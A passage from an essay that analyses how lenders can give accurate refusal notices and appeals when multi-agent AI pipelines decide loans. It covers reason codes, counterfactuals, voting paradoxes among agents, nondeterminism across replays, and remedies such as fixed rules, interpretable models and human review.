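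The notice would also have to state the size and direction of each change. One person in the data was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66% but not at 55%. Another had a monthly income of $4,100 and could get approval only by earning at least $581 less. If a lender finds such advice in a draft notice, its model has a fault.

### Three notices for the loan case

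The drafts below assume that the lender hasn't noticed the missing pay slip. A lender that sees in the trace that the second reading was skipped should order one before sending any notice.

A notice with standard reason codes could use two phrases from the sample form in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*:

> We have refused your application. Principal reasons: excessive obligations in relation to income; unable to verify income.

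A notice with attribution shares could give the Shapley values of the two failed tests:

> We have refused your application. Factors in this decision: debt payments compared with income, 50%; income not verified, 50%.

A notice built around the recorded income could read:

> We have refused your application for two reasons. Your debt payments of $1,400 a month are 50% of the $2,800 monthly income we recorded, and our limit is 43%. The recorded income also differs from the $4,000 you stated, so we treated your income as unverified. Either reason was enough for a refusal. An automated system took the $2,800 figure from one pay slip. If you tell us by [date] that this figure is wrong or that we missed a document you sent, a member of staff will check your original documents and we will decide again. You do not need to reapply.

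The reason codes cover both failed tests, so this notice is recourse-valid, but it doesn't mention the misreading or the skipped check. The applicant might pay down debts until the payments fall to $1,204 a month, which is 43% of $2,800, and send in the same two pay slips. If the document agent misses one again, the lender will refuse again because the incomes still don't match. If the agent reads both, the applicant will have paid down the debts unnecessarily, since the loan would have passed with payments at the original $1,400.

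*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) describes a mortgage applicant in much the same position, whose debt-to-income ratio is wrong in the bank's records. The bank could truthfully tell the applicant that a lower ratio would have led to approval, but they still wouldn't learn that the recorded ratio was wrong.

The shares are correct arithmetic for the final rule, but applicants could misread them. An applicant could easily mistake the first "50%" for the debt ratio, which happens to be 50% too. They could also infer from the equal shares that fixing one problem would get them halfway to approval, when the lender would still refuse the application. The lender could trace the shares back further and attribute the whole refusal to "recorded income", but that would identify the right item without showing that it was wrong. In other cases, a notice based on shares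 can omit a misreported entry altogether, as in Shanklin and colleagues' example of two interacting factors.

The notice with the recorded income is accurate even though the $2,800 is wrong, because the lender presents it as the figure it recorded, not as what the applicant earns. It covers both grounds and makes clear that fixing one would not be enough. Someone who sent two pay slips can see immediately that the lender read only one. The drawbacks are that the notice is long and relies on the applicant to read it and reply. If the $2,800 were right, the applicant would have no error to correct, but could use the 43% limit to work out how far the debt payments had to fall.

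### What people do with explanations

Researchers have rarely tested explanations like these on people. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) cites a 2021 review in which only 21% of studies of counterfactual explanations included a user test, and 7% compared methods by testing them with users. Surveys suggest that current practice confuses many people. PYMNTS's *63% of Cardholders Don’t Understand Credit Limit Decisions* is based on a survey of 2,199 cardholders. In an older survey of lenders, reported by CNNMoney (2014), only 10% translated their disclosures into Spanish. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) describes applicants for US food assistance who received vague reasons for a refusal and couldn't correct the problem.

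*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) reports the most relevant experiments. In each one, about 100 people acted as careers advisers to invented students whom an employer had turned down for an internship. They read the employer's feedback and chose courses for the student to take before reapplying. The feedback was either a ranked list of the three most important skills, much like reason codes, or a counterfactual, meaning an example of skill levels that would have succeeded. Participants earned a bonus for plans that worked, and a larger one if the student could finish sooner.

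The two formats led to almost the same success rate, 77.2% for reason codes and 78.5% for counterfactuals. When the timetable made the counterfactual slow to follow, successful plans took an average of 2.90 semesters with counterfactuals and 2.47 with reason codes, because most participants copied the example even though a quicker route existed. Bars showing the weight of each skill didn't improve results over the plain list. Showing two counterfactuals side by side raised the success rate, but when neither suited the timetable, participants still took longer than with reason codes. Although counterfactuals served people no better, 74% chose them over reason codes, so a lender shouldn't settle on a format just by asking customers which one they like.

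These results are a good argument for letting people choose how to improve, but a weaker one for sending bare reason codes in the loan case. In the experiments, strength in one skill could make up for weakness in another, so almost any improvement helped, whereas the loan applicant faces two separate tests. The students' records also contained no errors for the participants to find.

### How many reasons to give

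The CFPB's guideline of four reasons suits a scoring model, where many inputs each lower the score a little and the fifth most important rarely matters much. It works less well when every failed rule blocks approval by itself. Among Arunkumar V's refusals with four or more reasons, the smallest change that led to approval involved 4.5 facts on average, so a person who fixed only four would often be refused again.

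A lender can list more than four reasons, so it can include every failed rule of this kind. If the list is long, the lender can group the failures by a fact they share, as the recorded-income notice does. Arunkumar V accepts a shorter notice for benefit refusals as long as it makes clear that other reasons also apply.

Careful wording can keep an applicant from working on the wrong problem. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) found that people preferred sentences that told a rejected borrower why a smaller loan wouldn't have helped over ones that said only that it wouldn't have. In the loan case, the lender could write: "Even if your debt payments had been lower, we would still have refused, because we had not verified your income." The reason also has to be useful. One of the paper's samples gives the borrower's age, 57, which the borrower can't change. In such cases the lender should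 say plainly that no change on the borrower's part would alter the decision.

### Which intermediate outputs to disclose

Most of the dozens of intermediate outputs a pipeline can produce for one application don't belong in a notice. The lender should include an output if the applicant can verify it and if correcting it could change the decision, which the lender can test by replay. The $2,800 meets both conditions. The credit score fails the second because the applicant passed the credit check. A fraud score usually fails the first because nobody can compare it with a document, so the lender should disclose the details that lowered it instead.

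Some of the outputs worth disclosing are labels. A participant in the food-assistance study wondered whether a caseworker would count money lent by a relative as a loan or as unearned income. An agent reading a bank statement has to make the same choice, and the applicant can't correct a wrong label without knowing which one the agent picked.

Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises the researcher Kerry Thornhill's October 2026 comment on Colorado's draft rules and gives an example from hiring. A rejected candidate can't act on being told only that the employer considered "employment information". If the employer discloses that it recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, the candidate can dispute the record, how the employer applied the requirement or the conclusion it drew. Thornhill proposed this much detail because Colorado's rules don't yet require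 it.

### Trade secrets, fraud and gaming

One reason for lenders to disclose less is that competitors could copy the model. Upadhyay and colleagues note that someone with enough counterfactuals could reconstruct a decision rule. But the recorded income reveals almost nothing about the model, because it comes from the applicant's own documents. The 43% limit reveals more. If the lender left it out of the notice, the applicant with the misread pay slip could still spot the mistake, but someone whose true ratio was 50% wouldn't know how much they had to lower it.

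In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts assessed explanations of a bank's decisions under the GDPR and saw no conflict of interest between the bank and its customers in disclosing them. This is weak support for openness because most of the experts also found the explanations unhelpful for understanding the decision, and disclosing them may have caused no conflict only because they contained so little.

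Fraud is a better reason for withholding details. If an agent suspects that a pay slip is forged because of its typeface, a lender that says so tells the forger what to fix. But an honest applicant whose employer uses an unusual typeface needs to know which document caused the trouble. The lender can write that it couldn't confirm that the March pay slip came from the employer, and invite the applicant to have the employer confirm it, which is easy for an honest applicant but not for a forger. Arunkumar V similarly contrasts computer security, where a full list of reasons can help an attacker probe a system's access rules, with benefits claims, where the claimant loses time and payments with each incomplete answer.

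Applicants might also game the system by improving their record without becoming more likely to repay. Paying down debt does make repayment more likely, because it leaves the person with less to repay each month. An applicant could invent a second pay slip, but they could do that before receiving any notice, and the lender can check a new document as strictly as the original ones. The objection is strongest for factors that are easy to change and unrelated to repayment, such as the tone of a letter. A lender that relies on such a factor should remove it, because keeping it secret would only hide the problem.

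### The appeal

Suppose the applicant replies that they sent two pay slips. The lender assigns the appeal to a reviewer, and an agent writes in a summary that the documents don't support the stated income, debt payments come to 50% of income, and the rule requires a refusal. Each of these statements matches the trace, so a reviewer who relied on the summary would uphold the wrong decision.

The reviewer therefore has to open the pay slips rather than just have the document agent try again. It is best to write down the income on the slips before looking at the agents' figure, which might influence the reading.

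Once the reviewer has found the $4,000, they should enter it at the document agent's step and rerun the pipeline from there. Correcting only a later result, such as the debt ratio, would leave the other ground for refusal in place. The lender should also correct any stored copy of the figure, or the applicant's next application may start from $2,800 again.

An applicant may accept every figure but argue on appeal that an agent drew an unfair conclusion from them, for instance that two recent job changes mean unstable income. Thornhill's comment distinguishes this kind of challenge from a request to correct data. The reviewer still needs the source documents, but also the authority to reject the agent's conclusion.

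Thornhill also asks for protection against avoidable harm while a review is pending, and for a record, made during the review, of what the reviewer considered. In the loan case, that record would show an auditor whether the reviewer opened both pay slips or only read the agent's summary.

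## Change the pipeline when its decisions have no stable reasons

In the loan case, an investigator could find the reason for the refusal because correcting the income led to an approval. In the two invented cases below, the agents read every document correctly and the lender keeps a complete trace. Closer analysis still can't find a proper reason for the refusal, because the problem is how the pipeline reaches its decisions.

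### A majority for each condition and a majority against the loan

A lender's policy is to approve a loan if the applicant has both adequate income and an adequate credit history, and to refuse it otherwise. Three agents assess the application separately and vote on the loan, and the majority decides.

| Agent | Adequate income? | Adequate history? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Approve |
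| B | Yes | No | Deny |
| C | No | Yes | Deny |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Deny |

Every agent applied the policy correctly to its own findings. But neither reason for denial has majority support, so the lender can't truthfully say that it found the applicant's income or credit history inadequate.

Legal scholars first described this pattern in courts with several judges. *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004) gives the example of a contract dispute in which the defendant is liable only if the contract was valid and the defendant broke it. If three judges split as the agents did, a vote on liability clears the defendant, while separate votes on the two issues make the defendant liable. Kornhauser and Sager call this the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit (2002) showed in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that the same problem, which they call the discursive dilemma, can arise in any group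 that has to answer connected questions.

The lender can still give the applicant a cause and some advice. The cause is agent B's finding on history, agent C's finding on income, and a rule that counts only votes on the loan. The advice is to settle either of the two doubts, because one agent would then switch and the loan would pass by two votes to one. But the lender has no ground for the refusal, since its policy calls for approval when both conditions are met. An honest notice could list both doubts, but it would have to add that most of the agents disagreed with each one.

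### What each way out costs

List and Pettit proved that no voting method can avoid the problem in every case if it must work for any combination of rational individual views, give every member equal weight and treat every proposition alike. Such a method cannot guarantee a collective view that answers every question, contains no contradiction and includes whatever follows from it.

The loan case shows why. Two agents say that the income is adequate, two say that the history is adequate, and two say that the applicant doesn't meet both conditions. A method that treats all agents alike and all propositions alike must accept all three claims or reject all three. Accepting them produces a contradiction. So does rejecting them if the method has to answer every question, because the income and the history would each be judged inadequate while the applicant would be judged to meet both conditions.

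Groups can avoid this problem by relaxing one of the requirements. Members can talk until their views converge. Agents can do this by exchanging messages, but they may never agree, and if they persuade one another, they no longer provide three separate checks. A group can also give one member the final say, which makes the other agents only advisers.

Another option is to have the agents vote on each condition and let those results decide the outcome. In the loan case, this approves the loan even though two agents voted against it. List and Pettit show that this method can produce a result no member supports. In their example, three employees are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss is bearable. Each employee doubts a different condition, so each condition gets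 a majority, but nobody supports the sacrifice. Similarly, a lender with three conditions could approve a loan that all its agents would refuse.

A group can also require more than a simple majority. With three connected questions, List and Pettit's guarantee against contradiction holds only if each finding needs the support of more than two thirds of the members, which on a panel of three means all of them. The agents in the loan case don't all agree on any question, so the panel would make no findings. List and Pettit warn that such a group would rarely get anything done, but a lender can pass undecided applications to a person.

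### Which vote makes fewer mistakes

Kornhauser and Sager cite a proof by Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz that neither voting on outcomes nor voting on conditions is always more accurate. Rabinowicz also showed that voting on outcomes is at least as good at avoiding false positives, which in lending are wrongful approvals, and that voting on conditions is at least as good at avoiding wrongful refusals. Suppose each agent judges each condition correctly 80% of the time, and errors are independent across conditions and agents.

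| Applicant's true position | Correct decision | Wrong when agents vote on the loan | Wrong when agents vote on conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets both conditions | Approve | 29.5% | 19.7% |
| Meets one condition | Deny | 6.9% | 9.3% |
| Meets neither | Deny | 0.5% | 1.1% |

With these invented figures, voting on conditions would wrongly refuse about ten fewer of every hundred good applicants. It would also approve two or three more of every hundred applicants who meet only one condition. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many applicants of each kind the lender sees and how much a default costs.

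Yes-or-no votes also ignore how sure each agent is. An agent that is 70% sure the income is adequate and 70% sure the history is adequate should be only 49% sure that both are, if the two are independent. It would vote yes on each condition and no on the loan. Kornhauser and Sager use this kind of case to argue that a vote on outcomes sometimes makes better use of what the members know.

Kornhauser and Sager (1993) therefore reject any fixed rule for courts. In *The One and the Many*, they propose a "metavote", in which judges who face the paradox discuss how serious the consequences are, whether the issues are independent and similar matters, then vote on which method to use. This is a poor model for a lender because, once the agents have voted, choosing the method means choosing the result, and no applicant would be present to hear the argument. A lender should choose its method before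 it sees any applications.

### The same file, denied 13 times out of 20

In the other invented case, an investigator replays a refused application 20 times without changing anything. The pipeline denies the loan 13 times and approves it seven times. The facts in the file were the same in every run, so they can't explain why the recorded run ended in a denial rather than an approval.

Comparing the runs may narrow the search. Suppose the applicant was out of work for six months, and one agent described this gap as "unexplained" in all 13 denials and as "between jobs" in all seven approvals. The rest of the pipeline reacted to each description the same way every time.

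The lender could then give the agent's description as the reason, since the trace proves that the description caused the recorded denial. But nothing in the file explains why the agent chose that description, and in seven other runs it chose a different one.

The lender could instead say what made a denial likely. If the lender removes the gap from a copy of the file and the pipeline denies that copy only once in 20 replays, the gap raises the denial rate from about 5% to about 65%. That is useful, but it describes how the pipeline generally behaves and would be equally true if the recorded run had ended in approval.

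Any ground for these decisions would have to come from the lender's policy. If the policy treats a six-month gap as a reason to refuse, the seven approvals were mistakes, and if it allows such gaps, the 13 denials were. If the policy doesn't mention gaps, the lender has no ground for either result.

The most effective advice would be to apply again. At a denial rate of 65%, someone who sent in the same application three times would have a 73% chance of at least one approval. Twenty replays are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. It could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%, so the investigator can't even be confident that denial is the more common result.

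### How consistent current models are

The best models now give very consistent answers to simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, running each question six times. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% on a much harder standard, which required answering four versions of a question correctly four times each. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from answers that changed between runs.

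The results also show how often four runs of the same question would include both right and wrong answers, which is closer to what a replay measures. The figure was about 0.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, between 2% and 3% for the rest of the top five, and about 25% for the smaller GPT-6 Luna. Each of these questions has one correct answer, but "Is this work history stable?" may not have one.

Hiring is closer to lending in this respect. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, had models grade 572 CVs on seven criteria, such as skills and seniority, and ran the process seven times. A fixed formula turned the grades into a score. A CV's label of "fit" or "not fit" differed from its usual label in 1.7% of runs with GPT-6.1 Sol and 5.6% with GPT-6 Luna. The shortlists were much less stable, because a small change in a score matters much more to a candidate near the cut-off.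 On average, a run with Sol left out 18% of the usual top five and a run with Luna left out 30%, partly because the coarse grades produced many ties.

Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, found that Claude Opus 5 departed from its usual verdict only once in 960 runs on 32 invented financial cases. In that run it cited a single missed payment and referred a credit application to a person instead of approving it. Han points out that this was defensible, which makes such changes hard to recognise as errors.

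Adding agents can make decisions less consistent. Han used a small model with 3 billion parameters to assess 32 real home-equity applications. With one agent, 86% of runs matched the most common verdict for the application, compared with 62% when ten agents passed reports along a chain. A lender would probably use a better model, and the single agent's score is less impressive than it looks because its most common verdict was approval for every application.

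A decision can also stay the same across repetitions while the reasons for it change. In a test with a more capable model, Claude Sonnet 5, Han compared the figures and recommended actions that agents produced at each step. With ten agents, these never matched at every step across all repetitions of a case. The test is strict, because it ignores whether different outputs mean the same thing and each extra step adds another chance of a mismatch. A lender that replays a refusal should still check whether the reasons recur as well as the decision.

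Consistency also does not show that a decision is sound. When Han removed the randomness from the single small agent, it approved all 32 applications in every run, including 12 that a conventional credit model had refused. Ul Haq and colleagues tested a model called Laya that always gives the same output for the same CV. Adding just a name to the CV pushed 16% to 24% of Laya's shortlisted candidates out of the top five.

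### Fixed rules and votes on conditions

The most direct remedy is to let agents gather and check facts while a fixed rule makes the decision. The lender can then calculate every reason for a refusal from the rule, as Arunkumar V recommends for eligibility decisions. But no one can see how the agents arrived at the facts without checking the documents, as the misread pay slip showed.

A fixed rule stabilises decisions only if the facts it uses are stable. In the study by Ul Haq and colleagues, the models didn't choose who was on the shortlists, but the shortlists still changed because the models' grades did. In the employment gap case, a rule that refuses applicants with an "unexplained" gap would still produce 13 denials out of 20. A rule that refuses anyone with a gap of more than five months would deny the loan every time, as long as the agents read the dates correctly. But it would also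 refuse people with good explanations that the rule doesn't list as exceptions. Arunkumar V's study doesn't compare the accuracy of fixed rules with that of agents that decide for themselves, so the size of this drawback is unknown.

If the policy needs judgements that no rule can make, the agents can vote on each condition instead of on the loan. You can then explain every refusal by naming at least one condition that a majority found unmet. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) points out that a group that votes only on conclusions has no collective findings on the premises to report. Voting on conditions doesn't show why each agent voted as it did, and a finding decided by one vote may change on a replay. The method also has the drawbacks described earlier, including the occasional approval that no agent supports.

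### Structured fields instead of free text

When agents send one another sentences, the wording can affect how the next agent responds. A lender can have them fill in fields instead, such as "gap in employment: 6 months" and "document explaining the gap: none". *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that a model's output in a controlled process may vary between runs as long as the differences don't affect anything that matters to the process. With fields, an agent can word its working notes differently in each run without changing the decision.

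Fields also make the earlier methods of explanation easier to use. Every application has the same list of inputs, so the lender can calculate attributions, change one value at a time and see where two runs diverged. But the fields don't show how the agent arrived at each value. A "work history" field with the options "stable" and "unstable" would bring back the original problem, because the agent could still choose differently each time.

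Fixed fields mainly disadvantage people whose circumstances the designers didn't foresee. An agent that could have written "paid in two currencies by the same employer" may have to enter one figure and drop the rest. A field for doubts, such as "number of pages the agent couldn't read", would preserve some of the warnings that summaries tend to lose.

### Interpretable scoring models

Zhu and colleagues distinguish models that people can understand directly from methods that explain an opaque model afterwards. Scorecards are directly understandable, and so are explainable boosting machines, which learn a separate curve for each input, plus a few for pairs of inputs, and add up the results. A lender can read off what each input contributed without approximating the model.

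Interpretable models can be about as accurate as other models, though people often assume they are less accurate. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested this by using survey answers to predict heart disease. The explainable boosting machine, which is interpretable, had an AUC of 0.843. The four main alternatives, which included boosted trees and neural networks, scored between 0.843 and 0.844. The interpretable model also took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while one of the neural models took more than 19 minutes. Credit data may behave differently, but they also often come as a table of numbers and categories. The constraint in the Wells Fargo simulation did not reduce accuracy either.

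The lender still has to choose a reference case and check the inputs. An interpretable model also can't read a pay slip, so agents or staff have to supply those inputs.

The lender has to keep old versions of the model too. Han retrained a simple credit model on more data and changed nothing else. Its overall accuracy stayed almost the same, but 23 of 1,937 decisions changed. One applicant's score fell from 0.558 to 0.549, just below the 0.55 threshold for refusal. The new version would have referred that application to a person, so the lender couldn't use it to explain the old refusal.

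### Sending unstable cases to a person

A lender can also run each application several times before deciding, and send it to a person if the results differ. With five runs, the application with a denial rate of 65% would give five matching results about 12% of the time, so the lender would catch it the other 88% of the time. Milder instability is harder to catch, since an application that the pipeline denies 10% of the time would give five matching results 59% of the time. Five runs also take five times as much computing, and the method misses errors that recur in every run.

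With some models, a lender could spot unstable decisions without replaying them. Ul Haq and colleagues also tested decision models, which output probabilities for a fixed set of options instead of writing text. One of these, Jev, changed a CV's label in only 0.7% of runs. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that when Jev judged the same material five times, its verdict changed only where its average probability was between 40% and 60%. A lender could send all applications in that band to a person. The material was exam answers and health advice, so the lender would need to check that the pattern holds for its own applications.

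The person can give reasons that the pipeline couldn't, as long as they decide from the documents. If they read only the agents' messages, their decision may depend on which of the 20 runs they saw. The main drawback is the staff time this takes, and borderline applicants also wait longer for a decision. People are inconsistent too, which limits how much this remedy can achieve.

### Whether such a pipeline should decide at all

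Han argues that an organisation may delegate decisions to agents only while it keeps enough evidence to explain and reconstruct those decisions. Han also says the organisation should renew its approval whenever the model, the arrangement of the agents or the evidence it keeps changes significantly. Zhu and colleagues similarly want interpretability to be a basic design requirement rather than something engineers add later.

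According to Kornhauser and Sager, Philip Pettit takes a similar view of human groups. He holds that a group may impose a decision on its members only if it has committed itself to the reasons for that decision and the members have had a chance to contest them. By this standard, the three agents' refusal is unjustified, because the panel as a whole supports no reason for it.

Kornhauser and Sager reply that a group can justify an outcome without agreeing on the reasons. They imagine a community split into three equal groups over a law restricting abortion. One group wants to keep the law, another wants to relax it for the sake of equality, and the third wants to relax it for the sake of personal autonomy. Neither principle has majority support, but two thirds of the community think the law is unjust, and Kornhauser and Sager consider that reason enough to change it. A lender could similarly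 justify refusing a loan by saying that two out of three careful assessments went against it.

Human inconsistency also supports the lender's case, because a standard of perfect consistency would rule out human decision-makers too. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites research on a UK clinical exam for doctors in which differences in examiners' strictness alone changed about one in 25 pass or fail results. It also cites a study in which 28 people graded computing work using a shared marking guide. They showed almost no agreement, and individuals were inconsistent when they regraded the same work. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, people answered 91% of the questions correctly, fewer than the best models did.

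But the comparison with courts and committees fails in several ways that matter to applicants. Judges who disagree usually publish their separate reasons, which the losing side can use in an appeal. An applicant normally gets one notice from the lender and never learns that the agents disagreed.

Members of a court or community also have a claim to an equal say, which Kornhauser and Sager rely on when they object to overriding a two-thirds majority. AI agents have no such claim, so a lender treats no one unfairly if it ignores its agents' votes on the loan and counts only their findings on the conditions. It needs to consider only how this affects accuracy.

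Agents may also be less independent than they look. Kelly and colleagues found that models from different companies tended to fail on the same questions. In one set of four closely related spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. Two agents that vote against an applicant may therefore be making the same mistake, especially if they run on the same model. Human colleagues share blind spots too, but a lender can't assume that three agents provide three independent opinions.

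Finally, a lender can run a pipeline on the same case 20 times with no memory of the earlier runs, which nobody can do with a committee. Once the lender knows that a refusal was largely a matter of chance, it can't honestly defend the refusal as its considered judgement.

For consumer lending, the strict view is more convincing. The lender chose the design, the law requires specific reasons, and limited evidence suggests that interpretable models needn't be much less accurate. The case for accepting a defensible justification is stronger where nobody can write the conditions down in advance, as when an employer compares candidates' writing samples. Human assessors would disagree about the samples too, and a rejected candidate could reasonably accept an explanation from someone who had read the work and could defend the choice.
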